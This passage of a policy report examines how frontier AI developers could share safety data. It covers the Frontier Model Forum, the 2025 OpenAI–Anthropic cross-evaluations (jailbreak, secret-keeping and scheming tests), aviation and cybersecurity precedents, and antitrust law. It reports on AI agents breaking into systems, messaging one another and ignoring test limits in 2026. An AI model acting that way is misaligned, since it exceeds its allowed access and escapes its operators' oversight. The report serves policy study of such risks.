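Separate review teams, which lawyers call clean teams, let a few people see a rival's data while keeping it from everyone else in their company. Firms planning a merger often use them. Each member of the safety body would choose reviewers with no say over products, have them read the data on a separate system and let them report only a conclusion, such as "our test environment has the same weakness". Members of the Frontier Model Forum work under a similar restriction and may use shared data only for listed safety purposes. But reviewers can't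 forget what they have read, and the engineers best able to fix a weakness are often building the next model. If those engineers can't see the details, the fix may be worse.

Computation on encrypted data goes furthest, because nobody has to see the figures at all. Suppose three companies had 4, 1 and 7 incidents and want to know only the total. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

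| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (4 incidents) | 10 | −9 | 3 |
| Company B (1 incident) | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| Company C (7 incidents) | 6 | 8 | −7 |
| Sum that each company announces | 14 | 4 | −6 |

The announced sums add up to 12, the correct total, and no company has seen another's count. Real systems split each count so that a single part reveals nothing about it. In a group this small, though, Company A can subtract its own count from the total and learn that the other two had 8 incidents between them.

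A related method lets two companies find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Hugging Face's records of the attack included the name of an OpenAI server. If developers had kept an encrypted list of the servers they used for testing, Hugging Face might have found the match before OpenAI worked it out on 20 July.

These methods work well for numbers and lists but poorly for explaining why an agent misbehaved, which usually requires somebody to read the transcripts. They also don't verify that the figures a company enters are true. If Company C reported 2 incidents instead of 7, the total would be 5 too low, and the encryption would hide the false figure along with the honest ones. Somebody would have to inspect Company C's own records to catch the error.

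## What pooling safety data has achieved in AI, aviation and cybersecurity

Encryption can hide a company's figures from its rivals but doesn't ensure that the company supplies them. A voluntary agreement that six companies signed in March 2025 provides some evidence of how much frontier developers share when nobody forces them. Airlines and banks have shared safety and security data for much longer, and with more legal protection.

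### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) began in July 2023 with four members and later added Amazon and Meta. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety work and intends to contribute. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six people, one employee from each member company. Four of the board members have job titles in policy or public affairs.

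The FMF is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act spends at least $9 million a day on AI development, so it spends the equivalent of the FMF's 2025 revenue in about eight hours or less. The FMF's accounts don't show how much each company paid.

The FMF also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founding members and several philanthropies paid for. One grant helped fund a 322-question test of whether AI models can help solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics can use the test as well as companies. The FMF has also published guidance, for example on when a model's knowledge of biology calls for stronger safeguards. Outsiders can read and criticise this work but can see very little of the data members exchange.

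The FMF spent about a year working out the sharing agreement with its members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from.
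- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

None of the three categories is specifically for incidents. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, for example, began with a fault in a test environment, not in a model. Anthropic could have reported the models' hacking as a capability of concern, but none of the categories clearly covers a warning about a badly configured test. The gap is strange because the FMF itself recommends voluntary sharing as the best way to handle near misses.

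The break-ins of summer 2026 were a hard test of the agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been part of it for over a year when OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs in late May, but Anthropic did not search its own records until after OpenAI's public admission in July. Anthropic would probably have started sooner if it had received a useful warning through the FMF, though OpenAI's staff may not have understood enough to send one.

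### What members have shared, and what outsiders can't check

In February 2026 the *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF had used some of this information to write guidance and build test data for dual-use requests, meaning requests for information with both legitimate and harmful uses. In May the FMF wrote that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

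Neither document gives the number of items shared, names a problem that was fixed or says how many members contributed. Six companies may be exchanging warnings every week, or two of them may have sent the others a file of old jailbreaks. Outsiders also can't check how quickly a warning travels, which matters a great deal when attackers are already using a weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) said the details of how companies implement and use the agreement were unclear. Felstead likewise found very few public details about how members share, and the two FMF documents that followed added few more.

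The FMF could publish more without exposing anyone's secrets. If it announced that five of its six members had submitted 40 items in a year, and that the median item had reached the other members nine days after discovery, outsiders could tell that the scheme was active but rather slow, and rivals would learn nothing about any model. If only one member submitted items the next year, and only three of them, outsiders could tell that the scheme was failing.

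The FMF plans to extend the scheme. In February it intended to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the FMF, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May, and by early December it does not appear to have announced a trial. Neither Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. The government doesn't automatically get the information either. In slides for a US government workshop in May, the FMF said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

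### Sharing to stop rivals from copying models

The best-documented use of the FMF is to share information about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing this information to detect Chinese competitors that distilled their models in breach of their terms of service. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

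This seems to conflict with what Chris Meserole, the FMF's head, told Congress two months later about members' legal caution over distillation. Both can be true if the companies shared signs of copying, such as suspicious accounts, but did not plan a joint response.

Commercial interest probably explains much of this, since all three companies lose sales to copied models and can exchange such signs without revealing how their own models work or admitting a mistake.

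There is also a safety argument, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. The FMF reports that members share jailbreaks too. This brings them no obvious extra sales, but one company's jailbreak often works on other companies' models, so a member that shares one can expect useful ones in return. Showing that the companies will share against their own interests would require a case in which a member promptly told its rivals about its own embarrassing failure, and the FMF has not published one.

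### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the safety of the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on sale. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public interface that paying customers use, though both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests. Neither company had to hand over an unreleased model or explain how it had trained one.

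The results did not favour one company throughout:

| What OpenAI tested | How | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to get a password out of a model that has instructions to protect it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly better than the Claude models, but mostly because of grading errors |
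| Avoiding false statements | Factual questions, with no access to the internet | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; OpenAI's models answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming (deceiving people or breaking rules to reach a goal) | 13 simulated work situations, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

The jailbreak result shows why automatic grading needs to be checked. OpenAI used an automatic grader, and when its staff read a large sample of the apparent failures, they found that the grader had often marked polite refusals as failures. It made this mistake with every model, but more often with the Claude models. A joint body that published the raw scores would have told the public that Anthropic's safeguards were clearly weaker, when most of the gap came from errors by OpenAI's grader.

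The factual test raises a harder problem, because the companies could agree on the numbers and still disagree about which model was safer. On one set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. If that ratio were one to one, a model that answered 30 questions out of 100 would get 15 right and 15 wrong, while a model that answered all 100 would get 50 right and 50 wrong. A doctor might prefer the first model, and someone who checks every answer might prefer the second. A body like SAFA would have to choose a pass mark, and its choice would affect how well each member's models did.

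Each scheming score was an average over 13 situations, and OpenAI warned that a few extreme results could dominate it. A model that schemed in 65 of 100 runs of one situation and never in the other 12 would score 5%, the same as a model that schemed in 5% of runs of every situation, though the two would need different fixes. OpenAI had also developed almost all the situations by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

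OpenAI considered the exercise worthwhile, mainly because Anthropic's tests confirmed what it had already found and put its models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic found that OpenAI's models could improve in several areas, including refusing to help with misuse. OpenAI replied that it was already working on these and that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, did better. The findings therefore didn't cover OpenAI's newest flagship model when they were published. The tests also couldn't have delayed the release of the models they covered, because they began after those models were released.

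OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again. The Information first reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier in 2026, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and dangers in each other's models. The agreement would again have covered only released models, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

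*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed for unknown reasons, but the article relies on another outlet's summary of the reporting. The companies do not appear to have published a second round of tests since.

Ehsan suggests that trade secrets and fear of liability explain the collapse. Trade secrets seem a less plausible reason than liability, since each company would have tested models that anybody could already pay to use. Distillation is a possible worry, because a tester collects many answers, but the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent it. On liability, Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. The models in this deal would already have been on sale,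 but a company that kept selling one after a written warning could face a similar legal risk. The participants haven't explained what went wrong, so all of this is guesswork.

### Aviation: protecting the person who reports

Chris Lehane of OpenAI cited airlines as a precedent for the companies' cooperation on safety. American airlines do share a lot of safety data, but through systems that the government set up, pays for and protects.

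The best argument for these systems comes from a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Washington's Dulles airport, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

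The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme in 1975 for reporting mistakes and hazards. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the agency that received their reports could also take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

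Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can all send in reports. NASA's analysts read them, call the sender if they need to know more, and remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA gets about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than 2 million in all.

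In return, reporters get limited immunity. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident;
- it did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days.

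The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it may not use the report itself as evidence. The exceptions are accidents and crimes, which the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore gains by reporting it quickly, even if nobody else noticed.

This immunity protects individuals, while most proposals for AI protect companies. An OpenAI engineer who regretted letting the test continue after the alarm in June 2026 would have had no equivalent of NASA to report to. AI companies could create part of this protection without a new law by promising not to discipline employees who report an honest mistake to an outside body within ten days. That promise wouldn't protect the company from prosecutors or plaintiffs.

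NASA tells users of the ASRS database that the number of reports does not measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. Reports of a particular error may double because the error has become more common or because a union has reminded its members to report it.

A newer programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), partly solves this by using data that aircraft record automatically. The FAA and the airlines started it in 2007. More than 40 airlines, which together operate nearly all US commercial flights, contribute flight-recorder data and their employees' safety reports. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds and analyses the data. It gives the FAA and the industry combined results with the airlines' names removed. Each airline can compare itself with the average but not with a named competitor. FAA rules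 prevent the agency from using flight data from approved programmes to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

An early ASIAS study looked at flights into the San Francisco Bay Area on which an alarm had warned the crew that they were too close to the ground. The combined data showed alarms clustering over the same high ground, and the FAA changed procedures there to keep aircraft further from it. A single airline would probably miss such a pattern. For example, if 20 airlines fly the same route and each gets one alarm every two months, each would probably put its few alarms down to bad luck or pilot error. Together they have ten a month in the same place, which suggests a problem with the route.

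It is harder to show that pooling has made flying safer overall. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, calculated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS only started in 2007, so it can't explain most of that fall. Better cockpit warning systems, training and engines also helped.

Pooling data also doesn't improve safety unless someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they were much closer.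 The FAA could have found this pattern before the crash using data it already had.

### Cybersecurity: a law that protects companies

Companies in the same industry often face the same hackers. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged each critical industry to set up a centre for sharing warnings about them, and banks opened one of the first in 1999. There are now more than 20 of these information sharing and analysis centres, in sectors such as electricity, health care and aviation. Most are non-profits funded by members' fees. A bank that spots an attack sends the centre technical details, such as the attacker's network addresses, and can ask it to leave out the bank's name. The centre passes the details on with a colour code that shows how widely recipients may share them.

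In 2012 and 2013, attackers tried to knock the websites of large American banks offline by flooding them with traffic. The banks exchanged details of each attack through their centre, so a bank that hadn't been hit yet could prepare. This resembles the AI developers' work on distillation, because the banks had a common enemy and could share a list of hostile addresses without revealing anything about their business. Social media companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist content for similar reasons.

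Many companies still worried about lawsuits, and Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical facts that identify an attack or a security weakness, and measures to defend against them. It offers companies that follow its rules several kinds of protection:

- Competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging this information, or by helping one another, for a cybersecurity purpose.
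- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that complies with the act.
- A company that gives information to the government does not lose trade secret protection or legal privilege, and the public can't obtain it through a freedom of information request.
- Regulators generally can't use the information to take action against the company that shared it.

Before sharing data, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The act doesn't allow price fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets, and sharing is voluntary.

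The Banks-Schiff bill on AI has a similar list of excluded conduct. But the 2015 act does more to cut the cost of a lawsuit, because it requires courts to dismiss a case promptly, while the AI bill would give companies a defence they have to prove.

The act's protection has become unreliable, however. Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years and let it lapse on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. It revived the act in November until the end of January 2026, then extended it until 30 September 2026. Any protection after that date depends on a further renewal, which makes it hard for companies to build a long-term system that relies on the act.

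### Was legal protection enough?

The act also required the government to set up a way of exchanging indicators. The Department of Homeland Security's system, Automated Indicator Sharing, has passed them automatically between companies and agencies since 2016. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%.

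The law gave companies the same protection throughout those two years, so it can't explain the drop. Sharing fell partly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns, which shows how much the system had relied on a few large sources. Quality was also a problem. The inspector general had found in an earlier review that many indicators lacked the background participants needed to act on them. A security team can do little with a network address if it doesn't know who used it, when or for what.

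Most participants also received indicators without contributing any. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sharing threat information with the department through the system. The other participants had the same legal protection and could read everyone else's indicators for free, so they had little reason to spend staff time writing their own.

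These figures show that companies with strong protection from lawsuits may still share very little if they get nothing useful back. They don't show that the act failed, because they cover only the government's system, and the act also protects companies that share through an industry centre or directly with one another. Security teams may have left the government feed because they preferred those channels, and without the act there might have been less sharing everywhere. The lapse in 2025 is a poor test of the act's effect because it lasted about six weeks and coincided with a government shutdown.

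The Hugging Face case supports the same conclusion. The 2015 act was in force in May and June 2026, and it probably covered some of what OpenAI knew, such as the flaws in JFrog's software. It would have been much less clear whether the act covered a warning that agents were sending one another messages and ignoring the limits of a test, because that describes how a model behaves rather than how an outsider attacks a computer. A new law could cover such warnings, but companies would still have to recognise the signs themselves.

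### How the cases compare

| Scheme | Protection for those who share | Who runs it | Government's part | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Mainly the terms of the agreement | A non-profit that the members control | None required | Attack methods, and possibly how capable a model is |
| OpenAI and Anthropic tests, 2025 | No special legal protection | The two companies | None | Little that a customer couldn't find out |
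| ASRS | Individuals escape penalties for many honest mistakes | NASA | Pays for it and grants the immunity | Almost nothing |
| ASIAS | The FAA can't use the data to punish honest mistakes | MITRE | Pays for it and helps lead it | Little about fares or business plans |
| Industry cybersecurity centres | The 2015 act, while in force | Mostly non-profits that members fund | Encouragement and some funding | Little about members' products |
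| Automated Indicator Sharing | The 2015 act, while in force | Department of Homeland Security | Runs it | Little about participants' products |

Immunity worked best when it gave an individual a reason to report. A pilot who reports a mistake may avoid a licence suspension. The 2015 act protects a company from being sued for reporting a hacker's address, but the company could also avoid that lawsuit by not reporting it.

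A neutral host made a clear difference in aviation, where pilots trusted NASA with reports they wouldn't send to the FAA. SAFA would face the same distrust as the FAA if it both collected incident reports and audited developers. It could instead have a separate organisation collect the reports, as the FAA did, and agree never to see the names of the people who filed them. That would cost little compared with testing models and wouldn't require an act of Congress.

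State backing gave the aviation schemes money and a credible promise of immunity. It also came with a regulator that could ground an airline, so airlines shared data voluntarily on top of many compulsory duties. The government also ran Automated Indicator Sharing, but participation collapsed, so public money and a legal mandate don't guarantee useful data. Lehane's comparison with aviation leaves out the regulator, and SAFA's founders have so far had to work without one.

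Commercial sensitivity may matter most for AI, because developers sell their models' abilities, and the results of dangerous-capability tests describe those abilities. An airline's record of a bad landing reveals little about the fares, routes and service on which it competes, and banks don't sell their lists of hostile network addresses. None of these schemes has shown that competitors will regularly give one another data about their most valuable unreleased products. The FMF agreement comes closest, since it covers capabilities of concern, and the FMF reports that members have shared some information about such capabilities. The FMF could make that evidence much stronger by publishing whether any of the information concerned an unreleased model.

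## How antitrust law treats shared data and joint safety standards

Test results for unreleased models are commercially sensitive, and sharing them with rivals can break antitrust law. No American court appears to have ruled on an exchange of AI safety data, so lawyers have to reason from older cases, mostly about prices or wages.

### When sharing data breaks the law

The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), which concerned 18 companies that shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the southeastern United States. A company would ask a rival for the last price it had charged or quoted a particular customer, and the rival usually answered because it expected the same favour later.

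The companies never agreed on a price, they exchanged information irregularly, and any of them could stop. The Court still found an agreement, because a company that asked for a rival's price was showing that it would give its own in return. The Court also found harm, even though prices were falling and the number of box makers had grown from 30 to 51. Companies that knew a rival's price usually matched it, which kept prices within a narrow range. Calling a data-sharing scheme voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does, therefore doesn't take it outside Section 1.

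The Court contrasted the box makers with two groups of companies that had won their cases in 1925. Flooring manufacturers had shared average costs without identifying the parties to any sale. Cement companies had told one another about specific customers, but only to catch contractors who ordered more cement than a job needed in order to get a lower price. AI developers that compare suspicious accounts resemble the cement companies, as long as each developer decides for itself what to do about an account.

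Justice Abe Fortas agreed with the result but wrote that exchanging prices was not illegal per se, so the government had to prove harm. He found enough proof in the record, including sharp price cuts in some periods when companies had stopped exchanging prices. Three dissenting justices were unconvinced, partly because a newcomer could enter the business for as little as $50,000. In *United States v. Container Corp. of America, et al* (1970), the U.S. District Court then barred the companies from exchanging prices on specific sales to identified customers if the purpose or effect was to stabilise prices.

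Fortas's view prevailed in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). Makers of plasterboard had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The Supreme Court said that exchanging information can make a market more competitive, so judges should apply the rule of reason and look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The companies argued that they had made the calls only to comply with a law against price discrimination, but the Court refused to exempt the calls from antitrust scrutiny on that ground. An AI developer that shared data to meet a safety commitment should expect a similar answer.

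*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) extended this reasoning to pay. An Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies, which employed 80% to 90% of the industry's skilled staff, had exchanged detailed salary data and used it to hold pay down. A federal appeals court let her case go ahead although she did not claim that the companies had agreed on salaries. The court considered how recent and specific the data was and whether the public could see it. The companies had shared current data and budget plans with one another but not with their employees, who could have used the figures to bargain.

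An exchange is therefore riskiest when a few companies dominate a market and share current or future information about their own prices, costs or plans without showing it to customers. Frontier AI has far fewer competitors than the box industry had, and entering it costs billions of dollars. But AI models differ in many ways, unlike the boxes, which were much the same from every company. These differences make it harder for developers to match one another's offers and for a plaintiff to prove harm.

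### A jailbreak, a test score and a release date

These factors produce very different answers for different kinds of safety data:

| What a developer tells its rivals | Likely antitrust risk | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | Low | Describe the attack and the fix, and leave out customers and product plans |
| An unreleased model's score on a hacking test | Medium to high | Send it to an independent tester that reports back only to the developer |
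| The date on which the model will go on sale | High | Don't share it with competitors |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. The same reasoning should cover most jailbreak reports, which resemble warnings about computer viruses. But a report can still raise concerns if it reveals a developer's plans to its rivals, for example by saying that the weakness will be fixed in the model it launches in May.

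Felstead lists projected release dates among the data that could help companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. Suppose Company A has a model ready in March but would save $30 million by launching it in June. A thinks there is a 50% chance that Company B will launch in April, which would cost A $100 million in sales if it waited. The expected loss from waiting is $50 million, more than the $30 million saving, so A launches in March. If B tells A that it has nothing coming before July, A waits and saves the $30 million. Customers get the model three months later, although neither company has promised anything.

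A might use the extra three months to make its model safer, but under the rule of reason that wouldn't count as a benefit to competition.

A test score for an unreleased model is harder to classify, because the safety body needs it but a rival could use it to judge how far ahead the developer is. Felstead notes a similar difficulty with joint testing, since a company with access to a rival's unreleased model may infer the rival's commercial plans. However, the body rarely needs to share the score with other members. Its staff could compare the score with a danger threshold and tell only the developer whether it had to add safeguards. If testing revealed a new kind of danger, the staff could warn the other members about it without naming the developer or the model.

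Sharing data through an intermediary lowers the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed data from competing meat processors and sent them reports with the names removed. The department alleged that the processors could often work out whose figures they were reading. *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the agencies signalled they were still focused on exchanges of sensitive information.

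Companies had a clearer rule until 2023, when the agencies withdrew a 1996 policy statement on health care. The statement set out a safe harbour for surveys of prices and costs, and lawyers applied it to many other industries. To qualify, a survey had to be run by an independent party and use data more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, and none could supply more than 25% of any figure. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), several antitrust experts asked for safe harbours to return, and one specifically wanted this statement back.

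Even if the agencies restored it, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could not use it with only its three founders. Three companies are too few, and at least one of them would inevitably supply at least a third of any total. The FMF's six members could qualify, but three-month-old data is of little use for stopping an attack.

### How companies captured two standards bodies

SAFA would also write standards. A good standard can help competition, for example by letting a hospital compare the safety of two models. But a standard can also shut a competitor out, as two Supreme Court cases show.

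The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time of *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but in 1971 a newcomer called Hydrolevel won over an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

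A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met with the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied with the code. ASME passed the letter to the same chairman to answer. He replied on ASME's stationery, implying that such a device would be unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers from buying its device.

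ASME argued that it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. The Supreme Court held it liable for triple damages anyway, because ASME had given these volunteers the authority to speak in its name. The Court thought liability would encourage standards bodies to supervise their volunteers. SAFA could face the same problem if an engineer on loan from Google answered questions about whether a competitor's safeguards met SAFA's standard.

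In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), companies manipulated the vote on a standard. The National Fire Protection Association was deciding whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 meeting. Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, brought sales agents, staff from unrelated divisions and a sales director's wife. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

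Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, and it argued that because many governments copied the code into law, the vote was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law generally protects. The Court rejected this defence. It said that private standard-setting can benefit competition when experts judge products on their merits and the procedure stops members with a financial interest from biasing the result. The plastic-pipe maker kept its jury award of $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

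Neither case required proof that the standard was technically wrong. Plastic pipes can give off toxic fumes in a fire, so the steel companies had a real safety argument that might have succeeded in a fair process. Open AI models also pose real dangers, and they take customers from SAFA's founders. If those founders wrote a rule that no open model could pass, a court would want to know who had voted, what evidence they had and whether the developers of open models could reply.

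Standards bodies usually try to protect themselves with open participation, a balance of interests, written reasons and a right of appeal. SAFA could let smaller developers, customers and independent researchers vote alongside its founders, and bar employees from interpreting rules in disputes involving their own company. Its plan to certify auditors needs the same care, because an auditor that lost its certificate after failing a founder's model would have an obvious reason to sue. The January issue of Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies have renewed their interest in associations that restrict competition through licensing and accreditation standards.

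### The American smog case

Standards can also harm competition without shutting anyone out, if the members agree to do no more than the standard requires. The closest American precedent began in 1953, when carmakers responded to public anger about smog in Los Angeles by setting up a joint research programme through their trade association. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution-control equipment royalty-free. Both steps could have speeded up research, because companies would share their solutions and would not have to repeat one another's experiments.

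In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had turned the programme into an agreement not to compete. Under the alleged agreement, no company would fit a new device before the others were ready or seek publicity for having solved the problem first. According to the department, the companies agreed in 1961 to delay the nationwide introduction of a device that reduced fumes from the engine's crankcase. They were already fitting it to cars in California and could have done so across the country a year sooner than they did.

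The clearest sign of delay is the carmakers' reversal on exhaust controls. California law would require the controls about a year after the state approved at least two workable devices. The carmakers told officials that they couldn't have equipment ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, so carmakers would have to fit one to their 1966 models or come up with their own. Within two months, the carmakers announced that they could equip the 1966 models after all.

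This shows the value of companies that had not joined the agreement. It doesn't prove that the carmakers had lied about the original date, because the threat of having to buy from outsiders may have made them work faster. Under California's rule, the first carmaker to develop a working device would have helped to impose a new cost on the whole industry, including itself, so all four companies could gain from moving slowly together.

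The companies denied wrongdoing and settled before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. A judge approved the settlement in October 1969. It imposed no fine, but the companies had to end the patent agreement, license their existing patents to anyone without royalties and stop exchanging certain confidential technical information. The settlement also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Without that restriction, the four companies could keep telling regulators that a standard was impossible to meet, and none would have a reason to contradict the others.

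Antitrust law did little for people harmed by the smog. Farmers who blamed it for damage to their crops sued the carmakers, but in 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not claim damages because they had not been harmed as participants in the market where competition had suffered. Victims of an AI accident could face the same obstacle if developers had secretly agreed to limit their spending on safety.

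### The European emissions case

Forty years later, German carmakers made a similar agreement about diesel engines. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A car can remove most of them by injecting AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about this system. The European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the sizes of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much fluid an average car would use. Each company then knew that the others were not planning to clean exhaust much better than the law required. They had the technology to do so and could have competed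 on it.

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the agreement. All three admitted their part to settle the case. The Commission did not accuse them of agreeing to cheat on emissions tests; Volkswagen's cheating was a separate scandal. The agreement would be illegal even if their cars met every legal limit, because EU law specifically forbids competitors from agreeing to limit technical development.

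The Commission also told the carmakers it had no objection to them standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid and jointly developing software to control the dose. Shared parts and methods can make a clean system cheaper without limiting how clean any company makes its cars. An agreement on tank size does limit how clean the cars can be, because a car can't use more fluid than it carries.

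AI companies could make the same mistake over safety testing. Suppose three developers plan to test their next models for 60, 40 and 30 days. Their engineers meet and agree on a standard of 30 days for everyone. The average falls from 43 days to 30, and every company can advertise that it meets the industry standard. A rule of *at least* 30 days would let the more careful developers test for longer, but they might still cut their testing after learning how little their rivals planned to do.

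SAFA could reduce this danger by basing its minimum on evidence about how long testing takes to find problems, without asking members about their plans. Its charter could also protect each member's right to exceed the standard, adopt a safeguard early and advertise doing so. In both car cases, the engineers had good reasons to meet. The problem was that they also discussed how much each company would do and when, which they didn't need to know to solve a technical problem.

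### How companies can get legal certainty in advance

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that frontier developers have more room to work together on safety than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Miller, a lawyer at the firm Vinson & Elkins, thinks that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. The main ones protect companies from different people:

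| Route | What a company gets | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions | A suit by anyone else, or by the department if it changes its mind |
| Advisory opinion from the FTC's commissioners | A promise that the FTC won't act against a company that relied on it in good faith, unless it first withdraws the opinion | A suit by the Justice Department, a state or a private plaintiff |
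| Advisory opinion from FTC staff | An informed view that doesn't bind the commissioners | A suit by anyone, including the FTC |
| Notice of a joint venture under the 1993 act | Rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages | A suit by anyone, but for less money |
| Notice from a standards body under the same act | The same protection for the body | A suit against its members for triple damages |

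To get a business review letter, companies describe a specific plan to the Justice Department. According to Felstead, the department can reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. He suggests that AI developers may have avoided asking because they fear the department would decline to say, which would leave them more uncertain and give the enforcer a file on their plans.

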